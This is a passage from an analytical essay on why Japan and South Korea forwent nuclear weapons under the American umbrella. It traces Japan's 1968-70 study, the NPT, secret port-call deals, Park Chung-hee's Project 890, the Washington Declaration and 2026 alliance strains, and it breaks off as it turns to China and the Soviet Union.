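The most thorough of these reports came from the political scientists Yonosuke Nagai and Michio Royama, the nuclear chemist Hidetake Kakihana and the journalist Hisashi Maeda. The group first met in January 1968 and studied whether Japan could build an independent nuclear force and whether doing so would make it safer.

They answered the first question in September 1968, concluding that a few plutonium bombs would be "possible and relatively easy" to make but a useful force would not. The reactor at Tokai produced perhaps 100 kilograms of plutonium a year in its spent fuel, all of it under international inspection, and Japan did not yet have a plant to extract it. They estimated that making a bomb would take six years and at least four test explosions, and that developing missile guidance would take eight years or more. A modest force would cost about 61 billion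 yen a year for ten years. A small but high-performance one would cost about 202 billion, nearly half of Japan's defence budget at the time.

The second part, finished in January 1970, dealt mostly with Japan's vulnerability. Half of Japan's population and its main industrial plants lay in the corridor between Tokyo and Osaka, so Japan could not tolerate a single hydrogen bomb there. China's population was far more dispersed. In terms of the deterrence inequality, Japan would have been threatening a loss that China's leaders might think they could bear, while Japan's own loss in any exchange would be close to total.

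The group also considered whether Japan should copy France, which had built its own weapons once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. It thought China would probably have such missiles in the 1970s, and warned that Chinese nuclear blackmail could then destroy confidence in the American umbrella. But Japan faced two nuclear adversaries, while France faced only one. Japan had no diplomatic relations with China and an unresolved territorial dispute with the Soviet Union, so it lacked the channels that help keep a nuclear standoff stable. The group concluded that a Japanese bomb would alarm both countries, make Washington suspicious and leave Japan less secure.

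This reasoning depends little on the umbrella. The 1967 report had called reliance on American deterrence "imperative", but Nagai and Royama's group expected the umbrella to become less believable and still advised against a bomb, because they thought Japan would be worse off with one.

The study is somewhat uncertain evidence of what the government thought. Its foreword already assumed that Japan would join the NPT as a non-nuclear state, and Kishi believes the office wanted arguments that would win over the public. Royama published the second part in a book in March 1970, though he recalled that the office had at first held the work back because it could not predict the conclusions. When the newspaper Asahi Shimbun revealed the study in 1994, many people still took it for secret research into a bomb.

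### Signing in 1970, ratifying in 1976

Japan signed the NPT in February 1970, a month before it came into force, and then took more than six years to ratify it. The 1967 report had listed what Tokyo wanted from the treaty: freedom to make defence arrangements against nuclear threats, gradual disarmament by the nuclear states, civil nuclear research and regular reviews.

Inspection was the main practical obstacle to Japan's ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany and its neighbours belonged to Euratom, the European atomic energy body, whose own inspectors would do part of the work. Japan did not want to face stricter checks than its commercial competitors, and it did not reach terms with the International Atomic Energy Agency until 1975. Some conservatives in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party also disliked giving up the weapons option for the treaty's initial 25 years,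 particularly after the American withdrawal from Vietnam made them question American promises.

Prime Minister Takeo Miki met President Gerald Ford in August 1975, while Miki was trying to get the Non-Proliferation Treaty through parliament. In their joint announcement, Ford said that the American commitment to defend Japan applied to an armed attack "whether by nuclear or conventional forces". The statement imposed no new duty on the United States, but it made public an assurance that Johnson had given Sato in private. Japan ratified the treaty in June 1976. The timing suggests that the statement helped Miki with the doubters in his party, but the settlement over inspections had come first, and it is hard to tell whether Japan would have ratified with only one of the two.

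### Ships, ports and Okinawa

The third principle depended on what "introduction" meant, and the two governments had privately agreed on a narrow meaning before Sato announced the principle. In 1963 Reischauer told the foreign minister, Masayoshi Ohira, that Americans understood the word to cover placing or storing nuclear weapons on Japanese soil. Ohira accepted that it therefore would not apply to weapons on ships in Japanese ports, as Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Ohira approved entry of nuclear-armed vessels in 1963* reports. A year later American officials feared that Tokyo was moving away from this reading. According to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Documents show U.S. pressed Japan in 1964 not to reverse*, they told the embassy to seek clarification at the highest level it could reach.

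American warships carried nuclear weapons into Japanese ports while Japanese governments told voters that no such weapons entered the country. Reischauer, by then retired, caused an uproar when he said so in 1981, although History News Network's *Could Japan Ever Become a Nuclear Weapons State?* notes that he thought it was common knowledge. According to Dawn, the government's spokesman was still saying in 2008 that nobody had brought nuclear weapons into Japan.

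The United States had stored nuclear weapons on Okinawa. It removed them when it returned the island in May 1972, which allowed Sato to apply his three principles there. But in November 1969 he and President Nixon had signed a secret minute that would let the United States bring nuclear weapons back in a great emergency, after consulting Japan, which would agree without delay. Wakaizumi, who had negotiated the minute as Sato's secret emissary, disclosed it in a 1994 memoir.

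A new government opened the files in 2009 and 2010 and acknowledged the tacit understanding on port calls. These arrangements were deceptive, but they also show that Sato thought protection required letting American forces operate as they wished. He was willing to mislead voters about the third principle to allow this, but he did not seek a similar loophole in the other two.

### Japan's weapons option

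Japan also kept the ability to build nuclear weapons fairly quickly, which specialists call nuclear latency. Wakaizumi recommended this in 1964, in case a bomb became unavoidable. He wanted Japan to stay ahead of China in science and industry, and to demonstrate its lead with civil nuclear power and satellites launched on Japanese rockets. A Foreign Ministry paper of September 1969 also said that Japan should always maintain the economic and technical potential to produce nuclear weapons.

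Japan's potential to build nuclear weapons comes from two civil technologies, enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, to a few per cent for most power reactors and about 90 per cent for a typical bomb. The same kind of centrifuge can do both. Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and that plutonium can go into new fuel or a weapon. Japan is the only country without nuclear weapons to have pursued reprocessing on a large commercial scale into this century.

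*Japan one step from crossing nuclear red line*, a Chinese state-media commentary in Global Times that also quotes the 1969 paper, cites an official Japanese figure of 44.4 tonnes of plutonium at the end of 2025 and says this would be enough for about 5,500 warheads, which is correct at 8 kilograms each. The commentary omits that most of the plutonium is in Britain and France, which reprocessed the fuel for Japan, and that international inspectors monitor what is in Japan. Tayal, in *How Dependable Are US Security Guarantees For Japan, S. Korea?*, gives an estimate of three to five years for Japan to build a credible arsenal. A first crude device might take less time, but according to the 1968 study, building one is not the difficult part.

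Japan's ability to build a bomb probably gives it some leverage over Washington even when nobody mentions it, because American officials know that a frightened Japan could build one and so have reason to keep it reassured. Sato may have had this in mind when he told them in 1965 that Japan was capable of making one. But the 1967 records show no sign of the threat, though he was asking for both a renewed promise of protection and the return of Okinawa. He disclaimed any interest in nuclear weapons, and the Americans were the ones making demands.

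Washington also has leverage over Japan's nuclear technology. In 1977 the Carter administration objected to Japan's first reprocessing plant, which was to process fuel of American origin, and Japan had to negotiate before it could start the plant. An agreement that took effect in 1988 gave Japan general consent to reprocess such fuel, a permission South Korea has long wanted. Since 2018 either government has been able to end the agreement on six months' notice. Japan's latency therefore depends partly on American goodwill, which Japan would put at risk if it used that latency as a threat.

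### The umbrella and the other explanations

Public opposition is the usual explanation for Japan's restraint, and it explains a lot. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 made nuclear weapons abhorrent to most Japanese, and even politicians who felt differently had to take that into account, as Sato admitted to Reischauer. According to the 1968 study, it was doubtful that a government could get even the necessary engineers to agree to work on a bomb. Opposition has lasted. Tayal reports that 56.7 per cent of supporters of the present, rather hawkish, government oppose acquiring nuclear weapons. In South Korea, polls show clear majorities in favour, and because it has the same guarantor and some of the same adversaries, the umbrella cannot account for the difference.

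Public opinion does not explain why officials also decided against a bomb in private discussions. In their reports, they emphasized cost, geography and diplomatic isolation. Fuel was another constraint, because in 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union had a near-monopoly on enriched uranium, and Japan's planned reactors would depend on a supplier that opposed a Japanese bomb. This dependence mattered more after the 1973 oil crisis, when Japan was counting on nuclear power to reduce its oil imports. It matters less today because nuclear power supplies a much smaller share of Japan's electricity than it did before the 2011 Fukushima accident.

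The guarantee made these constraints easier to accept. If the United States had left in 1965, Japan's cities would have been just as vulnerable and it would still have depended on foreign fuel, but its leaders would have faced two nuclear-armed neighbours alone. Wakaizumi's advice to keep a weapons option suggests that he did not think the other obstacles would prevent a Japanese bomb in all circumstances. Fear of losing the alliance also discouraged Japan from building one. The 1967 report warned that Washington might take a Japanese bomb as a sign of distrust, which could undermine the security treaty. Kennedy had threatened to leave West Germany if it went nuclear, but neither Johnson nor McNamara made such a threat in the 1967 talks with Japan, and they had little need to because Japan already feared losing the alliance.

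On this evidence, the umbrella was one of several reasons for Japan to forgo nuclear weapons that each seem sufficient on their own, and perhaps not the strongest. It seems to have mattered most as insurance that let Japanese leaders follow public opinion and avoid the cost of an arsenal without feeling defenceless.

### Takaichi and the third principle

Japan has since gained a more regular say in how the umbrella works. In 2010 Japan and the United States began the Extended Deterrence Dialogue, where officials discuss nuclear and conventional deterrence, usually twice a year. In December 2024 they announced guidelines for extended deterrence that cover consultation and communication, but did not publish the text. South Korea has a comparable consultative group with the United States. Neither arrangement gives the ally nuclear weapons or a veto over American use of them.

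Doubts about the nuclear umbrella have grown regardless. A CNBC story reposted by Formosa Deportiva says the 2026 American National Defense Strategy no longer explicitly mentions extended deterrence. Japan is due to finish revising its National Security Strategy and two related defence documents by the end of 2026, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants to use the revision to loosen the third principle.

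She had already called the ban on introducing nuclear weapons unrealistic in a 2024 book, according to *日本考慮增加緊急例外條款 允許美國核動力艦艇停靠港口加強核威懾* (洪, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of reporting by the Japanese newspaper Sankei. She also wrote that, as a minister, she had asked colleagues to delete the current strategy's promise to "adhere" to the principles. Her coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, wants a "realistic review" of the ban and would consider nuclear sharing.

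As prime minister she has been vaguer. At the Hiroshima and Nagasaki ceremonies in August 2026 she described the principles as current policy but did not promise to keep them. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN attacked this omission in *Takaichi's nuclear ambiguity signals Japan's remilitarization drive* (2026). Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports that she told parliament on 14 October that the government still upheld the principles but that there was "still room for discussion" about their wording in the new documents.

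In November Japanese media reported a proposal to keep all three principles formally but let an American ship carrying nuclear weapons visit temporarily in an emergency. Fakti.bg's *Pyongyang* traces the idea to 2010, when Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada said that if Japan's security could not otherwise be guaranteed, the government of the day would have to decide and explain itself to the public. Later governments kept to Okada's position, and one senior official told Sankei that writing it into the strategy would be better than continuing to quote him.

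Supporters think a visit would have military value. Nobukatsu Kanehara, a former senior official, argues in The Japan Times' *Japan port call by a nuclear-armed ship would help deter China* (2026) that Tokyo should revise the principle. The evidence of military value is thin. If permanent deployments add no deterrence, as Fuhrmann and Sechser found, a short visit is unlikely to add much. American surface ships stopped carrying nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, and the US Navy's planned nuclear cruise missile is still years away. Sankei found that many defence-minded members of Takaichi's own party saw almost no practical use for the exception. A Foreign Ministry official thought the reaction abroad would make it a net loss.

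The proposal looks like an attempt to get a firmer American guarantee, as Sato tried to do in 1965. North Korea's news agency misread it as a step towards a Japanese nuclear arsenal. The exception concerns American weapons and would leave the bans on possessing and producing nuclear weapons intact. A government that distrusted the United States enough to want its own bomb would also have little reason to take political risks to admit American ships.

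The government is also considering removing a reference to the three principles from its arms-export rules, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026), which cites Asahi Shimbun. UA.News' *Japan considers changing non-nuclear reference in arms transfer rules* reports that a former minister from the ruling party objected that the reference had never hindered exports. By late November 2026 the cabinet had announced no decision on either change, and the ruling parties were due to discuss the security documents in December.

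## South Korea: a weapons programme stopped and a guarantee renegotiated

In the 1970s, South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a secret programme to build nuclear weapons, an option Japan had only studied. South Korea had signed a defence treaty with the United States in 1953, tens of thousands of American soldiers were stationed on its territory, and the United States had kept nuclear weapons there since 1958, but Park doubted that the Americans would stay.

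### Why Park doubted the Americans

Some of Park's doubts came from how Washington handled North Korea. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) recounts that North Korean commandos attacked the Blue House, the presidential residence in Seoul, in January 1968. Within days North Korea also seized an American spy ship, the Pueblo, and Washington negotiated for about a year to get the crew back. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane. President Nixon prepared a massive retaliation but never ordered it.

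Later that year Nixon announced what became the Nixon Doctrine. The United States would keep its treaty commitments and shield its allies from nuclear powers, but expected those allies to supply the soldiers for their own defence. In early 1970 he decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea, and the Seventh Infantry Division left in 1971. The US Department of State's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XIX, Part 1* claims that this did only "limited damage to bilateral goodwill". Park had objected strongly, and the historian Se Young Jang, cited in Burr's *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (2017), considers the withdrawal a major catalyst of Park's decision to seek nuclear weapons.

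Park had sent troops to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam, which gave him some leverage in Washington until that war ended. In 1971 he learned that Nixon was opening relations with China without consulting him, and he worried that Nixon might do the same with North Korea. Park feared abandonment because American soldiers were leaving South Korea and Nixon's diplomacy left him out, although Nixon had not reduced the nuclear part of the guarantee.

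### Project 890

In May 1972 a delegation of South Korean scientists went to France to arrange the purchase of reprocessing and fuel-fabrication technology, according to *After Détente* (Ostermann and Person, 2011). *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020) describes the plan's two stages. South Korea would first buy heavy-water power reactors and a research reactor from Canada, because weapon-grade plutonium is easier to produce in these than in ordinary light-water reactors. It would then buy a reprocessing plant from the French firm Saint-Gobain.

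Work on the weapon itself was less impressive. A CIA report of June 1978, cited by Hayes and Moon, found that one physicist and one explosives technician had been working on a design since 1972. Park authorised a proper design effort in December 1974 as part of Project 890, which also covered missiles and chemical warheads. The nuclear group had about fifty people and, in the CIA's words, "suffered from internal squabbling and technical incompetence". The missile team, which had more than 250 people by mid-1976, was redesigning an American anti-aircraft missile, the Nike Hercules, to hit ground targets up to 350 kilometres away.

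Nobody in Seoul produced studies like Japan's of 1968–70. The CIA found no written assessment of the case for and against nuclear weapons, and no plan for who would control them. It concluded that in 1974 Park had decided only to acquire the ability to build a bomb. According to an American report from that November, which Burr publishes, Park had told Korean journalists that he had ordered bombs by 1977. The CIA's view seems more reliable, since it came after several years of watching the programme and fits the slow pace of the design work. Park might also have wanted journalists to think he was further along than he was.

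### How Washington stopped it

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, and South Korea was trying to buy the same type of reactor. That July the American embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that most senior South Korean defence planners wanted to be able to build nuclear weapons eventually. By early 1975 the embassy thought the first phases of a weapons programme had begun. Washington, which was also watching Taiwan, decided to block supplies of the technology.

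Canada acted first by making South Korea's ratification of the NPT a condition of its reactor sale. Seoul ratified the treaty in April 1975, the month Saigon fell. Washington then claimed a veto over the reprocessing of any fuel from American-built reactors. The claim relied on a reading of the two countries' nuclear agreement that White House staff called "tortured", but Seoul accepted the veto.

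The French reprocessing plant was harder to stop. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* set out a proposed approach in the summer of 1975. The embassy would warn Seoul that the plant endangered American civil nuclear aid, especially a pending loan for Kori-2, South Korea's second American-built power reactor. If South Korea dropped the plant, the United States would support its taking a share in a future regional reprocessing plant, which was never built. Lodal and Elliott complained that the State Department had treated the problem as separate from the American defence commitment. Park plainly saw the two as linked, since a second version of the memorandum noted that he had made the use of his nuclear option depend on whether American guarantees continued.

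In September the acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, refused to cancel the plant. He told Ambassador Richard Sneider that it was for study and research, and that Japan was doing the same without even belonging to the NPT. The South Korean ambassador in Washington argued in October that the plant was too small to matter. Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll replied that in a year of uninterrupted operation it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador admitted that this was "devastating" and that Seoul might have to cancel if Washington insisted.

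Washington insisted that Seoul cancel the plant. A memorandum published by the National Security Archive proposed telling Seoul that if it went ahead, the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2. The threat was credible because congressional committees had already warned that they were unlikely to approve the credits unless Seoul cancelled. In December, Assistant Secretary Philip Habib went from a meeting with Park to Park's chief aide and again urged cancellation. The aide promised "very careful consideration" (US Department of State cable, 1975).

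France told the Americans that it would not object to a cancellation if someone reimbursed Saint-Gobain for the $4 million it had spent. In January 1976 Park ended the negotiations with France. HNN's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, later agreed with the Canadian foreign minister that their governments had struck a "knockout blow".

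The rest of Project 890 continued for most of 1976, and American threats broadened. In May Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told his South Korean counterpart that the United States would review its entire relationship with South Korea if Seoul sought nuclear weapons. Park suspended the project that December. He kept his civil reactors and American help with nuclear research, and in September 1977 he allowed the missile work to resume under an American range limit of 180 kilometres.

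### Why Park gave way

Hayes and Moon think the main reason was that Washington had shown Park it would fight. In August 1975 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger assured him that the allies could defeat a North Korean attack without nuclear weapons. A year later, after North Korean soldiers killed two Americans at Panmunjom on the border, the United States mounted a larger response than Park had expected, sending warships and flying bombers within range of North Korean radar.

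The show of force may help explain why Park suspended the whole project in December 1976, but not why he gave up the French plant, which he did seven months before the killings at Panmunjom. The threat to Kori-2 and Canada's refusal to sell reactors to a country buying a reprocessing plant are better explanations for that decision. The CIA added that Park found it easier to stop because the weapons team had performed badly and he had no immediate need for a bomb.

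He had not expected such pressure either. His staff had noticed that Israel kept receiving American military aid despite suspicions that it was building nuclear weapons, and they concluded that Washington would eventually tolerate a Korean bomb too. This supports Miller's suggestion that the United States had no reputation for punishing proliferators before the 1970s. Once the threats came, officials in Seoul who wanted to end the programme argued that it endangered the alliance, which Hayes and Moon call the clinching argument.

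### Carter's withdrawal and the pledge of 1978

Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977 and within a week ordered a plan to remove American nuclear weapons from South Korea. He also intended to withdraw the Second Infantry Division, the last American combat division there. By May, South Korean officials and newspapers were openly discussing a South Korean bomb. The CIA took this as an attempt to reassure the public and put pressure on Carter, and a year later it found no evidence that weapons design had resumed. *The first nuclear crisis in the Korean Peninsula, 1975–76* (Choi 2014) argues that Seoul had used its programme as a bargaining chip before Carter took office.

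Carter withdrew about 1,500 soldiers and then reversed the policy in 1979. South Korea's talk of building a bomb probably did not change his mind. According to Hayes and Moon, American officials were already working to reverse the withdrawal for wider strategic reasons, and Park's threats mostly made them distrust him.

In the meantime Washington offered firmer promises. At their annual meeting in 1978, the two countries' defence ministers stated in a communiqué that South Korea was, and would remain, under the American nuclear umbrella. That year the allies also created the Combined Forces Command, which placed South Korean troops under an American general. Park found the command reassuring because it meant the United States would be in any war from the beginning.

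The explicit nuclear pledge is better understood as compensation for the soldiers Carter planned to withdraw, and as a way to keep Park from restarting the weapons programme. It was not given in exchange for his decision to stop, because he had suspended Project 890 two years earlier.

The earlier events fit both explanations of how a guarantee restrains an ally. Park sought a weapons option when American troops left, as we would expect if protection was compensation for restraint. He gave it up when Washington threatened him, as we would expect if the guarantee worked as leverage. However, the most specific American threat was to withhold a reactor loan. Withholding it would have done the United States little harm, while leaving South Korea would have damaged American interests across Asia, so Park had more reason to believe the threat about the loan.

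Carter's withdrawal plan also exposed a weakness in alliance coercion, because a guarantor that already plans to leave has less to threaten its ally with. The CIA warned in 1978 that weaker confidence in the American nuclear umbrella would help South Koreans who wanted a bomb, especially if American influence in Seoul also declined.

After Park's assassination in 1979, General Chun Doo-hwan seized power and badly needed American recognition. In 1981 he scrapped what remained of the nuclear and missile programmes, which helped him secure the Reagan administration's support for his dictatorship.

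### The weapons leave and North Korea builds its own

President George H. W. Bush removed the last American nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991, as part of a worldwide withdrawal of short-range weapons. The two Koreas then promised each other not to make or possess nuclear weapons or have enrichment or reprocessing plants.

Seoul did not revive its weapons programme when the United States withdrew its nuclear weapons in 1991 and left most of its soldiers in place. Park had sought a bomb after the 1971 withdrawal, which removed soldiers but not nuclear weapons. This supports Lanoszka's view that conventional forces reassure allies more than nuclear deployments do. But it is only one comparison, and much else had changed. By 1991 South Korea was a democracy far richer than the North, and the Soviet Union was collapsing.

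North Korea broke its side of the promise and tested a nuclear device in 2006, then tested missiles of intercontinental range in 2017. Once North Korean missiles can reach American cities, Seoul has the same reason to doubt the American guarantee that de Gaulle had. Pyongyang may therefore lower its estimate of p, the chance that Washington responds with nuclear weapons.

The inequality is even harder to apply to a war that North Korea is losing. Its leaders would have a great deal to gain from a nuclear strike that halted the allied advance, and less to lose from retaliation because they would expect to lose power anyway. A threat that easily deters an invasion might fail to deter such a strike. Sohn and Lee (2026), in *The Goldilocks Fallacy*, worry particularly about North Korea using a low-yield weapon on the battlefield, which they think neither ally could fully deter alone. Hayes and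 Moon argued in 2011 that superior conventional forces were almost certainly enough to deter even a nuclear attack, but they wrote before North Korea had missiles that could reach the American mainland.

### The Washington Declaration

In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said publicly that South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat worsened. Three months later he and President Biden issued the Washington Declaration. Its text is in the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Yoon Suk Yeol* (2023).

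| Subject | What the text promises | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Seoul has "full confidence" in American extended deterrence and recognises its "enduring reliance" on it | Any condition under which Seoul might think again |
| Consultation | Washington will "make every effort to consult" on any possible use of nuclear weapons on the peninsula | A veto, or a firm duty to consult if time is short |
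| Non-proliferation | Yoon reaffirms South Korea's commitment to its NPT obligations and to the civil nuclear agreement with Washington | Any new legal duty, or a promise never to leave the treaty |
| Nuclear Consultative Group | A new body will discuss nuclear and strategic planning | Authority over American weapons |
| Military roles | The allies will plan for South Korean conventional forces to support American nuclear operations | A South Korean role in delivering nuclear weapons |
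| Response to attack | A North Korean nuclear attack will meet a "swift, overwhelming and decisive response", backed by all American capabilities | A promise that the response will be nuclear |
| Visible forces | American strategic forces will visit more often, beginning with a ballistic-missile submarine | Permanent basing |
| Exercises | The allies will hold simulations of a nuclear crisis, including one with US Strategic Command | A fixed schedule |

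The declaration puts the promise to consult and Yoon's commitment to the NPT in the same paragraph. This is closer to a written exchange of protection for restraint than anything West Germany or Japan received, although the declaration does not make either promise depend on the other. South Korea gave up little beyond what it had already given up in 1975. But it publicly disowned the idea its president had raised in January, and its commitment to the civil nuclear agreement left American limits on its fuel technology in place.

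The Nuclear Consultative Group meets at the level of assistant secretaries and reports to the two presidents. Aju Daily reported a plan for four meetings a year, but the third meeting did not take place until June 2024. At that meeting the group adopted guidelines under which South Korea's part in an American nuclear operation consists of exercises and training, according to Sohn and Lee. The group can shape plans before a crisis and let South Koreans see more of them, but it cannot order or prevent a launch, which only the American president can decide.

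The Washington Declaration also does not give South Korea a role like Germany's in NATO's nuclear sharing. The day after the summit, a senior American official said he did not see the declaration as "de facto nuclear sharing", according to The Korea Times' *Washington Declaration will help deter NK threat but not 'nuclear sharing' agreement* (2023). The arrangement depends on who is president. Snyder, in *The Washington Declaration*, wrote that it needed American credibility to prove durable.

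### What South Koreans think about a national weapon

In a December 2021 survey of 1,500 South Koreans by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 71 per cent supported their country developing its own nuclear weapons. When asked to choose between a national arsenal and American weapons on South Korean soil, 67 per cent chose a national arsenal and 9 per cent chose American weapons. Tayal cites a more recent figure of 76.2 per cent in favour of acquiring nuclear weapons, but does not name the pollster or give the question, so it is unclear from the two figures whether support has grown.

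Foreign policy specialists are more doubtful. In early 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, surveyed South Korean officials, scholars and other specialists. Of the 175 who answered, 34 per cent favoured a national weapon and 53 per cent opposed it. The sample is small, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply, but the gap is large. Specialists probably think more about sanctions and losing the alliance, which a simple question about wanting a bomb leaves out.

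Firmer American promises might not reduce public support for South Korean nuclear weapons. In a survey experiment, the political scientist Lauren Sukin found that a more credible guarantee can increase that support. The public's preference for national over American weapons also suggests that many South Koreans want control over the decision to use them as well as protection.

### Trump's order and the Senate's answer

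On 16 August 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to "substantially reduce" the annual summer exercises with South Korea, which were about to begin and were due to involve 18,000 South Korean soldiers over 11 days. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders Pentagon to scale back joint exercises with South Korea* (2026), he thought the exercises were expensive and sent a hostile signal to North Korea, which he called "unthreatening and respectful". He also complained that Seoul had refused to help him denuclearise Iran. North Korea had tested a ballistic missile earlier that month.

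KSL's *Trump orders Pentagon to scale back joint exercises with South Korea* reports that Trump also stopped exercises in 2018, after meeting the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, in Singapore. He could at least present that decision as a concession in a negotiation. In 2026 he also tied the cutback to South Korea's refusal to help in a different war, which suggested that US protection on the peninsula now depended on South Korean support elsewhere. The order also damaged the Washington Declaration, since better exercises were among the things Seoul had received.

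Two senators who had urged Trump to reverse the order, the Democrat Mark Kelly and the Republican Thom Tillis, introduced the Reaffirming Extended Nuclear Deterrence Act in late September. According to The Korea Times' *Bipartisan US Senate bill reaffirms 'ironclad' nuclear deterrence pledge to S. Korea* (2026), the bill says the United States should reaffirm its "ironclad" commitments and demonstrate them through exercises, consultations and military deployments. It also credits the umbrella with discouraging allies from building their own weapons. In mid-October the bill had one cosponsor and had not moved past introduction. Even if it passed, it would not force a president to hold an exercise, because it states what the United States should do without requiring it.

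Congress has a stronger tool in its control of money. In July the House passed a defence bill that would bar using funds to cut American forces in South Korea below 28,500, as Herald Business' *US House passes NDAA restricting USFK cuts, cites need for shipbuilding cooperation* reports. The new version would also cover money authorised under other laws. The bill passed by only 216 votes to 212, and the Senate still had to agree to it.

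Both governments deny that the alliance is strained. South Korea's defence minister, Kang Shin-chul, said in October that his American counterpart, Pete Hegseth, had dismissed talk of strains as "fake news" (Bahk, 2026, *Defense minister says Hegseth dismissed talk of alliance strains as 'fake news'*). At the same meeting, the two sides postponed the defence ministers' annual talks until early 2027, which had not happened since 1998, according to UA.News' *Seoul and Washington postpone annual SCM until 2027*.

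Seoul had hoped to use those talks to set a date for taking over wartime command of its own forces. Bahk (2026) explains in *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027* that a South Korean general would lead the Combined Forces Command after the transfer. Park had valued that command because an American led it. His successors want more control over a war, but taking command could weaken one of the arrangements that would bring the Americans into it.

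### Enrichment, reprocessing and submarines

Washington has meanwhile become more willing to let South Korea have the technology it denied Park. Under the civil nuclear agreement of 2015, South Korea may not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel from its power reactors. Tayal writes that the country's spent-fuel storage is 98.1 per cent full. In August 2025, Trump and President Lee Jae-myung agreed to discuss reprocessing. That November, the White House published plans to allow both enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes.

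Four Democratic senators objected in January 2026. In a letter that appears in Gorge News Center's *MARKEY, MERKLEY, VAN HOLLEN, WYDEN URGE TRUMP TO KEEP LONGSTANDING BAN* (2026), they cite Park's programme, later illicit nuclear work and Yoon's remarks about a bomb. They also argue that a concession to Seoul would make it harder to refuse Saudi Arabia. Their concern about latency is reasonable. But South Korea has a real storage problem, and given what Japan is allowed to do, a refusal now looks more like distrust of Seoul than a general rule.

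South Korea also wants nuclear-powered submarines armed with conventional weapons. Talks on carrying out the two leaders' security agreements, including the one on submarines, began on 2 June 2026. The main difficulty is fuel. Jang (2026), in *U.S. Senate backs submarine cooperation with Seoul*, explains that South Korea may use American uranium only for civil purposes, so a submarine reactor would need a separate agreement. The Senate Armed Services Committee supported cooperation in June but asked the Pentagon to report on the proliferation risks by February 2027.

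Both projects could compensate Seoul by strengthening its position without a bomb. But they would also weaken the restraint they were meant to reward. In 1975 Washington could stop Park by withholding foreign technology and finance, but it would have far less to withhold from a South Korea that made its own fuel.

### Lind and Press's advice and its critics

Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press of Dartmouth College think Seoul should stop relying on the present arrangement. In a *Foreign Affairs* article summarised by the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, they estimate that North Korea has 50 to 90 warheads and expect it to be able to threaten American cities soon. They think Washington will then be more hesitant to use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea. They point out that Seoul already has submarines, aircraft and mobile missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, and lacks only the warheads themselves.

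They propose that South Korea either enter a nuclear-sharing agreement like NATO's or leave the NPT and build its own arsenal. In the second case, they want the United States to help protect South Korea during the transition instead of trying to stop it.

American protection during those years would address the usual objection that a new arsenal invites attack before it works. It would also remove the threat that worked on Park, which was the loss of that protection. But Article I of the NPT forbids the United States to assist or encourage any non-nuclear state to make nuclear weapons, including one that has left the treaty. Washington could perhaps keep its troops in place without breaking this rule, but it would have trouble explaining why a promise to guard the programme did not encourage it. It also could not guarantee South Korea's reactor fuel. Hayes and Moon warned in 2011 that if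 South Korea built a bomb, it would lose its uranium supplies from Australia and Canada, and both Koreas would be constantly tempted to strike first.

Vipin Narang, a former Pentagon official who helped lead the consultative group, rejected both a South Korean arsenal and nuclear sharing in a speech in Seoul in July 2026. Sohn and Lee report that he thinks a national arsenal would bring long-term pain and risk. He opposes sharing because bombs stored in South Korea might not be fully usable in a war and would divert resources from conventional defence. He would rather strengthen the nuclear umbrella with a low-yield cruise missile on American submarines.

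Sohn and Lee's criticism of Narang supports the case for nuclear sharing, although they were not responding to Lind and Press. They object that the submarine missile he proposes would leave every part of a nuclear strike in American hands, and they ask why South Koreans should have a smaller role than NATO allies. They want the United States and South Korea to decide first which American weapons are meant for a Korean war, then where to keep them, and finally who would deliver them.

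Nuclear sharing would be a much smaller step for South Korea than building its own bomb, and it would not require leaving the NPT. But an American president would have to be willing to send nuclear weapons back to the peninsula, and in August 2026 Trump considered even the annual exercises too hostile to North Korea.

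## The Soviet Union and its allies

Most of Moscow's European allies were not free to leave their alliance, so they lacked the bargaining power that this freedom gave South Korea with Washington. In November 1956 Hungary's government announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance founded the year before, and the Soviet army overthrew it within days. The term "compensation" fits Soviet protection of Hungary or Poland poorly, because it implies that they could have refused to forgo nuclear weapons. If either had started a weapons programme, Moscow could have stopped it with troops already stationed there.

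China is a better test. It was too large to occupy, the last Soviet troops left in 1955, and its leaders could say no.

### China takes the technology and declines the umbrella

Mao Zedong, the leader of newly communist China, went to Moscow in the winter of 1949–50 to negotiate an alliance. Stalin showed him a film of an atomic test. Their treaty committed each country to help the other against an invasion "with all means at its disposal", a phrase Soviet diplomats chose to hint at nuclear protection. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) argues that the visit left Mao more determined to have his own bomb.

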